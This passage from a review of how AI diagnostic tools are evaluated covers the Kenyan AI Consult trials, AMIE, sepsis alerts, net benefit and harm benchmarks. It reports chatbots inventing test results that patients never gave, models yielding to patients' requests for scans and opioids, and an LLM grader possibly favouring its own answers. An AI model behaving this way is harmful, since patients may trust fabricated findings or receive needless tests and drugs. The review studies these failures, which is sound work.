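Some of that support may be invented. In one example from Marimuthu and colleagues, Mistral 7B told a man that a blood-clotting result was high, though his message gave no such result. Another LLM checked the explanations and flagged 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's for including details that weren't in the patient's message. This figure is probably too high, because the checker also flagged reasonable inferences. The researchers also describe a suggestion that a new father might have postpartum depression as "biologically impossible", though men can have it. Still, an invented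 test result is especially dangerous for patients, who may assume that the software has information they don't.

There is less evidence on how to arrange a list of diagnoses, and the argument for grouping them by urgency rests mostly on logic. Readers can't tell whether a disease tops a ranked list because it is likely or because it is dangerous, and they may ignore a dangerous one near the bottom.

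### What a usable output would separate

For the man with upper abdominal pain who takes ibuprofen every day, a clearer output could give an ulcer as the likely explanation and, under a separate heading, name heart disease and pancreatic cancer as less likely but dangerous. It would also list findings that would change this assessment, such as weight loss, yellowing eyes or pain brought on by exercise. It would end with advice to go to hospital at once if he vomits blood or passes black stools, and to return to his doctor if the pain persists after a few weeks of treatment.

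A diagnostic program should attach a percentage to its likely diagnosis only if researchers have checked its calibration on similar patients. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a program for clinics with few resources whose calibration error was 27.5 points, and larger for the most serious conditions, so its developers decided not to present a probability as its main signal. The program first asks the clinician for more of the patient's history, then suggests tests, and names a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the results. This is a sensible response to poor calibration, but the paper doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions with the program.

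Naming dangerous diseases separately lets a reader take one seriously without thinking it probable. The British video experiment suggests that many patients want to know about such diseases, though hearing about them causes some worry. Briefly explaining why each one seems unlikely may help, since several participants valued knowing what the doctor had ruled out.

Listing the findings that would change the ranking gives the reader something to check, unlike a statement such as "70% likely". It also makes it easier to notice that a patient left out an important fact, as many did in the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues. But Yang and Wu found that a model can request a finding that doesn't improve its diagnosis, so evaluators should test whether the suggested findings distinguish the diseases on the list.

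Advice on when to come back protects the patient if the rest of the output is wrong. It should include a time limit as well as warning signs, because some serious diseases cause no dramatic symptoms. The British participants said they were very likely to return whichever video they saw, so the experiment could have shown only a small improvement. It also couldn't reproduce the cost, travel and embarrassment that keep real patients away. To learn whether the advice works, researchers would have to follow patients and record who came back and when.

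An experiment could compare how doctors and patients respond to this four-part output and to a ranked list of the same diseases. The cases should include some that the model gets wrong and some in which the patient has nothing serious, so that researchers can count unnecessary tests and visits as well as missed emergencies. The two formats should be about the same length, since people might otherwise trust the four-part output more because it contains more text.

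## Studies and trials in working clinics

Better wording can help a clinician weigh an AI second opinion, but only studies in working clinics can show whether patients benefit. Few such studies exist. The largest are two studies of AI Consult, a program used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. They measured different main outcomes.

### How AI Consult works

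Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, see most of Penda's patients, often without a doctor to consult. Each time an officer finishes an important part of the notes, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the program sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on but can keep the original decision.

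The program therefore comments on the officer's diagnosis instead of offering its own list. This avoids anchoring the officer, but the model reads the officer's opinion first, and in experiments by Lopez and colleagues, reading a doctor's opinion made models more likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes. An earlier version gave advice only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The current version runs automatically, so unlike Isabel, it doesn't depend on officers noticing that they need help.

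### The 2025 study of clinical notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the AI program to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counted as an error.

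After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The researchers calculated that the program prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the program and a treatment error in about 57%. Only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they weren't feeling better, so most of what the raters counted as errors made no difference that patients had noticed by then.

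Two doctors rated the same notes in 1,387 cases, and their agreement on whether there was a diagnostic error was poor (kappa 0.23). Random disagreement like this usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. Note length is a bigger concern, because a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would have received a low score. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

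The researchers also had LLMs rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the doctors' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. Clinicians had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, so another OpenAI model may have tended to rate them favorably. Korom and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes.

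The benefit also depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and either difference could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the program, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among the other clinicians, for whom the program ran in the background without showing its warnings. The study therefore measured the combined effect of AI Consult and Penda's efforts to promote it. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

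### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

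The table gives the main results. An adjusted odds ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with AI Consult, after allowing for differences between clinics and between officers.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
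| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Diagnosis rated appropriate | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The ratings in the last two rows come from a sample of 2,000 visits and clearly favour AI Consult. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the doctors may partly have been rating the model's text. The researchers also counted particular diagnoses and treatments and found no such improvement. Officers with AI Consult diagnosed no more high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition than those without it, and they prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often.

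### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult in the raw figures but less common after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread unevenly across clinics.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
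| Both clinics | 90 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 71 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often.

The real trial was similarly uneven. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the patients seen with AI Consult and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%. Officers also differed in how many patients they saw, and a few busy officers with unusual results can shift a raw total. The adjusted estimate allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the fairer comparison. It still depends on a statistical model, which is a reason for caution when the adjustment reverses the direction of the result.

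In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. That analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems.

Reports of the trial have usually given either the raw or the adjusted result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, 2.2% and 2.0%. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

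### What the trial could and couldn't detect

The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or a large increase in failures unlikely but is compatible with a modest benefit. If the estimate of five is right, the program prevents one failure for every 200 patients. At four cents per patient for the model, preventing one failure would cost about $8, not counting the cost of building and supporting the program.

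Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, depends heavily on how many of the relevant events occur. This trial had only 196 treatment failures among 9,347 analysed patients. Chance alone could make two groups of this size differ by about 27 failures, which is more than the 22 or so that a real 23% reduction would have prevented.

The researchers write that failures were rarer than expected, but they had planned for a failure rate of 2% without the program, almost exactly what they found. They were more optimistic about the program's effect, and enrolled enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 45,000 patients, on the same assumptions about clustering and patients lost to follow-up. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and the researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to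 detect modest differences in them. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the team, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

### Why better notes didn't lead to clearly better outcomes

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, doctors rated the notes better, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients provided this information.

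Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the officer writes. The harm from missing high blood pressure builds up over years, so the trial's 14 days were also too short to show it. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose, whom the officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it and the boy had recovered from his cold, he might not have counted as a treatment failure after two weeks. A tool could also shorten the search for a rare disease by years without affecting the number of treatment failures at two weeks.

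Short-term outcomes can look better after poor care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate ones. This may be because patients who expect an antibiotic are more satisfied when they get one.

The trial may also have underestimated the program's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. In that study, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the program, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If they kept avoiding them during the trial, the two groups would have differed less. The trial also added no incentives for officers to follow the advice, unlike the 2025 campaign.

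### The review of 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of doctors to review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases. At least 521 of the 716 unjustified choices involved ignoring some or all of the advice, since officers followed it fully in only 195 cases. But the panel judged from the records and couldn't know everything the officer had seen or what the patient could afford. Doctors in the kidney trial also often did not follow good advice.

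The panel rated 4.2% of alerts unsafe or inappropriate. That figure leaves out false alarms that were safe and appropriate, such as advice to record a missing temperature when it makes no difference to the patient. Njeri told NPR that about half the recommendations help her and that the rest are seldom wrong. The unhelpful ones could still lead officers to ignore the useful ones, a known problem with hospital sepsis alerts.

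The review also left out visits without a red alert, so it can't show what the program missed. The 2025 study gives some indication of this. The doctors rating the notes found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the program's last alert about the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green tick did not reliably mean that the diagnosis was free of error.

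### Evidence on harm

In the trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. The paper's summary calls the program safe, but its discussion says that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Finding no event attributed to AI Consult among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that upper rate would mean about 250 serious events a year.

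Korom and colleagues examined 12 safety reports from the 2025 study, two of which involved deaths, and found no case in which the program's advice had caused harm. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain. The officer didn't have AI Consult, but the program, running out of the officer's sight, had produced several red alerts. The other was a baby with low oxygen, whose officer had the program but may not have seen its warnings. These cases suggest that the program can recognise danger, but they can't show that either patient would have survived if the officer had acted on the warnings. The researchers looked for missed warnings only after they knew that something had gone wrong, so their review was open to hindsight bias.

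### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointments, and it took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. The clinician then received a summary, the full conversation and the list of diagnoses. The study had no comparison group without AMIE because its main aim was to find out whether the process was safe and practical.

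A doctor watched every conversation live and was to stop it if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the conversation or asked to stop, or if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. On three occasions the doctor spoke to the patient, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a mistake about the date of an operation. The doctor also talked with every patient afterwards.

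The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whom clinic staff had sent for emergency care. No patient in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so it couldn't test the failure that worried the researchers who audited ChatGPT Health. The study also required patients to have a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study.

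Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of the 98 cases with complete data. It was among the first three in 75% and first in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference standard depended on a clinician's judgement. Many of these clinicians had read AMIE's list, which may have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases than in those confirmed by a test, possibly by chance or because these patients had simpler illnesses.

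Another group of doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They rated the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had examined the patient and could read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had no examination findings or medical record. But the researchers had also shortened the longer list in each pair to match the other. AMIE's list was usually the longer one, so this removed many of the extra suggestions that could have led to unnecessary tests.

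Clinicians returned surveys on 60 patients but hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material for 16 of them. When they had read it, they found it helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. The study can't show whether those changes were improvements. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

Live supervision is a sensible precaution in a first study, but a doctor who watches a whole conversation saves no time. Brodeur and colleagues describe an arrangement that takes less of a doctor's time for Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, in which a doctor has to rate each reply within 15 minutes. A patient might act on a bad reply before the doctor rates it.

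A future trial could combine the strengths of the Boston and Kenyan studies by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without a tool and checking every patient's records some months later. Reviewers could then count each group's confirmed diagnoses and tests that found nothing.

### Emergency departments

Most emergency department research still tests models on existing records. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, five LLMs and 15 junior doctors diagnosed 154 past patients of a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the junior doctors. The Boston comparison of an OpenAI model with emergency doctors, described earlier, also used records. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that the results justify testing AI in clinical care.

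Some studies have compared a model with doctors on patients as they arrived. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* compared the two on taking a history, naming possible diagnoses, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. It included 32 adults in early 2024, who received their usual care from the department's staff. A study this small can show whether the process works but reveals little about safety. An error that affects one patient in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of not occurring among 32 people.

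*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* compared GPT-4's triage decisions with those of emergency doctors in Riyadh. A senior doctor, who didn't know either decision, reviewed only the cases where GPT-4 and the emergency doctor disagreed. This saves the senior doctor's time, but it misses emergencies that both underestimate. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agreed would show how often this happens.

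*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a test of SHAKED, a program that combines several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. According to *Nature Medicine*'s summary of the study, the program fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. Clinicians also often did not act on AI Consult's advice until Penda began its campaign. Researchers should therefore report weekly use, because an average over a short pilot can hide that most clinicians have stopped using the tool.

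## Weighing earlier diagnoses against false alarms

Most clinic studies of AI tools measure the benefit of correct suggestions more carefully than the harm from wrong ones. Wrong suggestions do harm when someone acts on them, or when they become so common that doctors stop reading the correct ones.

### How wrong suggestions do harm

A test for a disease the patient doesn't have can turn up something else, such as an unexpected shadow on a scan. Researchers use the term "cascade of care" for the phone calls, repeat tests and treatment that follow. For *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (2019), Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues surveyed 376 American internists who treat outpatients. Almost all of them (99.4%) had seen a cascade. Of the doctors surveyed, 77.2% had at least one patient who had an invasive test as a result, and 50.6% had at least one who was hospitalized.

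Most of the doctors surveyed (86.7%) said that cascades had harmed their patients. The most common harm they reported was psychological (68.4%), followed by the burden of treatment (65.4%), cost (57.5%) and physical harm (15.6%). These are percentages of doctors, so they don't measure how many patients were harmed. The response rate was 44.7%, and doctors with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

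In the same survey, 90.9% of doctors had also seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable. But 31.1% saw a fruitless cascade at least once a month, while 14.8% saw a useful one that often. When doctors described their most recent cascade, 81.8% of the cascades that found something important had also harmed the patient or the doctor, though harm to doctors included wasted time.

An AI tool could set off cascades of further testing even when its suggestion is quickly ruled out. If doctors scanned 1,000 people whom the tool had wrongly flagged, and a fifth of the scans showed something unrelated, they would have 200 new findings to explain.

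Doctors may also find it hard to ignore a suggestion. Among those who had followed up their most recent incidental finding, 30.8% had worried about being sued and 20.1% said the patient had asked for more tests. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The specialist could accept the warning and risk a needless biopsy, or reject it, which means writing down a justification and risking blame if the tool was right.

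Chatbots may also give in to patients' requests. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) found that LLMs in simulated emergency consultations gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The researchers suggest that the models give less weight to harms that are delayed or uncertain, as the harms of scans tend to be.

A wrong or unnecessary diagnosis can stay in a patient's record long after the test that led to it. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens, but one hospital study shows how a tool can change labels without a matching change in disease. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48% after wards adopted an AI system. An algorithm that looked for signs of sepsis in the records flagged about 9.2% of stays both before and after.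 The researchers attribute the rise to better documentation, which is plausible because the codes had been missing many probable cases. But doctors may also have begun to use the label for milder illness, and billing codes can't distinguish between these explanations.

Overdiagnosis is harder to detect than a false alarm because the diagnosis is correct. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) class detecting low-grade prostate cancer as overdiagnosis because only high-grade cancer benefits from early treatment. If a tool prompts a biopsy that finds low-grade cancer, an accuracy score counts the diagnosis as a success, even though the man has gone through a procedure and been given a worry without any benefit.

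### Epic's sepsis alert

The best-studied example of too many warnings is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool built into Epic's medical records software that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It raised an alert in 18% of them but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

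Even correct alerts often came too late to help. Only 183 of the patients they identified had not received prompt antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late.

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the study, replying that a higher alert threshold, which produces fewer false alarms, suits attending doctors and nurses. The two sides also disagreed about the reference standard. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

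A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested whether the model was only repeating what doctors already suspected. The researchers calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 50% is chance. It did so 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

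Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It performed better than the first version in all four, and only slightly worse when the test was limited to scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

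That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely use another's threshold. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before they had a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. In Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there to about 42%.

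The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They found six false alerts for every true one when they took one score per stay, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour. The higher figure is closer to what staff would experience, but it counts some useful early warnings as false because sepsis began more than eight hours later.

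Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same pause reduced the model's ability to tell patients apart almost to chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later alert that mattered. Hospitals may still need to mute alerts, since *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often ignored red alerts that a panel of doctors judged sound.

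These accuracy studies don't show whether patients do better with alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, in a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. It also raised the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 to 24.1 days. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a trial of a septic shock alert in which about 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare* reports that, after adjustment for existing trends, deaths fell in two of the three NHS hospital groups that introduced a sepsis screening tool, though one of the three used a paper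 tool.

Much of the first result may be due to the pharmacist, who was responsible for acting on the alert. The study's figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they don't measure how many others received needless antibiotics. An earlier study linked a sepsis alert to more antibiotic use and more infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that can multiply after antibiotic treatment.

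### Net benefit

To compare a tool's benefits with its false alarms, an evaluator has to put both on one scale. Suppose finding a disease gives the patient a benefit B, and a needless investigation does harm H. If the probability of disease is p, an investigation brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B. The lowest probability at which a person would investigate, called the threshold probability, therefore shows how bad that person thinks a needless investigation is compared with missing a case. Someone who would investigate at 1% but no lower is treating one missed case as 99 times as bad as one needless investigation.

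Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this threshold to calculate a tool's net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × p/(1 − p)

Researchers usually plot the result for a range of thresholds, which gives the method its name. The table applies the formula to the rare disease from the earlier section on probabilities, which affects 10 people in 100,000. The results are in units of correct diagnoses per 100,000 patients.

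| Flags | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 true, 1,000 false | 4.0 | −1.1 | −102.1 |
| 9 true, 100 false | 8.5 | 8.0 | −2.1 |
| 8 true, 10 false (after a second test) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

At a threshold of 1%, 1,000 false flags cancel 1,000 ÷ 99, or 10.1, correct ones. Subtracting 10.1 from the nine correct flags gives a result slightly below zero, so it would be better not to investigate these flags. Cutting the false flags to 100 makes the result clearly positive. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% also does, because each false flag then counts about half as much.

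The result is positive when the share of correct flags exceeds p. Here, 9 of 1,009 flags are correct, or 0.9%, so the result is positive at a threshold of 0.5% but slightly negative at 1%. A tool must also score higher than investigating everyone, which would score about −1,000 at a threshold of 1%.

An alert's net benefit can depend on which patients count as true positives. In the 2021 sepsis study, the alert flagged 843 patients with sepsis and 6,128 without it. If staff were willing to check up to 20 patients to find one case (a threshold of 5%), the false alarms would offset about 323 true positives, leaving a net benefit of 520 cases. But if only the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late could benefit from the alert, the net benefit would be −140.

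The basic formula also ignores the effort of using the tool. To account for it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the formula's result. If a doctor would read at most 20,000 AI-generated lists to find one case of the rare disease, the effort of reading 100,000 lists would offset the benefit of finding five cases, reducing the 8.0 in the table to 3.0.

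Net benefit also depends on calibration. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten. The model would still rank patients equally well, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one that separated patients better was also somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit combines separation and calibration in one figure.

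### Who should choose the threshold

Vickers and colleagues leave the choice for an individual patient to the doctor, who first discusses it with the patient. A man with young children may want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer. An older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait unless the risk is higher.

The right threshold depends on the procedure as much as on the person. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, so Vickers and colleagues think a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify, and one above 20% would be unreasonable. They consider a lower threshold plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. A blood test is safer still, but its threshold should account for what a false positive would lead to. If every abnormal result leads to a biopsy, the harm of the blood test includes some of the harm of the biopsies.

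The right threshold also depends on how much treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, doctors should generally investigate a treatable rare disease at a lower probability than an untreatable one, although some patients would value the diagnosis even without a treatment.

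An AI tool's threshold has to be set before any patient has had this discussion. The hospital should therefore agree on a range of thresholds with its doctors and with patients like those the tool will assess, before anyone sees the results. The tool's developer shouldn't choose, because a low threshold gives false alarms little weight and the developer doesn't have to deal with them. The threshold may also depend on who receives the warnings, as Epic argued. A nurse whose only task is to check alerts can handle more false ones than a doctor on a busy ward.

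### Many diseases and many actions

The standard net benefit calculation covers one disease and one action. A differential diagnosis may include a heart attack, which calls for an ambulance, and an underactive thyroid, which calls for a blood test in the next few weeks. These actions need different thresholds. Adding up a separate net benefit for each disease doesn't fully solve the problem, because one blood sample might test for four of the listed diseases and its harm would be counted four times. The calculation also gives every correct diagnosis the same value.

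*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to outcomes with several categories. It splits the categories into a series of yes-or-no comparisons, calculates the net benefit of each, and averages the results, weighted by clinical importance. When the method was used to compare models that estimate how dehydrated patients in Bangladesh are, two newer models did better than the World Health Organization's rules. But diseases on a list, unlike levels of dehydration, have no natural order, and an evaluator would have to choose a weight for every disease. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the original method to models that inform a continuum of decisions instead of a single choice.

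A simpler option is to score the list itself. McKinney and colleagues mention the Tversky index, which measures how well a list matches a reference list and can penalise a missed diagnosis more than a wrong addition. It is easy to calculate from written cases but doesn't measure what doctors do with the list. McKinney and colleagues consider decision-curve analysis most useful when a tool's output leads directly to an action. For a list of diagnoses, evaluators can get closer to measuring its effect on actions by counting the investigations doctors order after reading it.

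### Scoring harm directly

Some researchers ask doctors to rate the harm that each piece of advice could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed example, the NOHARM benchmark, which has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and ten variants of each. The researchers listed an average of about 42 possible actions per case, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweigh its harms.

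An AI system makes an error if it recommends something the doctors rated 3 or below (a harmful act) or leaves out something they rated 7 or above (a harmful omission). An error is severe only if all three doctors gave the most extreme rating. Across 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

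Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better. Wu and colleagues present this as a reason to count the harm of withholding AI. But patients without AI still have doctors, so the fairer comparison is with doctors' usual care. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, plans written with help from GPT-5.4 scored higher than plans written with conventional resources. As in the kidney trial, doctors left out many of the model's good suggestions.

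The finding that omissions dominate depends partly on the scoring. Each case has a long list of actions to cover, including counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. They also told the raters to ignore cost and strain on the health system. Many wasteful actions fell in the uncertain middle of the scale, which carries little weight, so a system could add several needless tests without lowering its score much.

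The severity weights are also debatable. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of the models, not because patients or doctors had judged severe harm to be 24 times worse than mild harm. The threshold in a net benefit calculation is also subjective, but it at least reflects a choice someone can explain.

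Later benchmarks divide harm in other ways. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm by omission and by commission. In every model with both averages reported, the average omission score was higher than the average commission score. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 2.28 for omission and 0.60 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it also did the grading and may have favoured its own answers.

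*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) deals more directly with false alarms by separating harm, which includes withholding care that a patient needs, from "overburden", which means recommending more care than necessary. Doctors did well on both measures. Models varied, and several recommended self-care much less often than doctors did. Similarly, in the ChatGPT Health audit, the tool sent many people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

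*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses several LLMs as a jury to score medical answers on kinds of harm that include psychological and economic harm and loss of autonomy. These cover some of the most common harms in the survey of cascades, and NOHARM mostly leaves them out. A jury of LLMs is also much cheaper than a panel of specialists, but the LLMs may all miss the same harms.

### A worked evaluation plan

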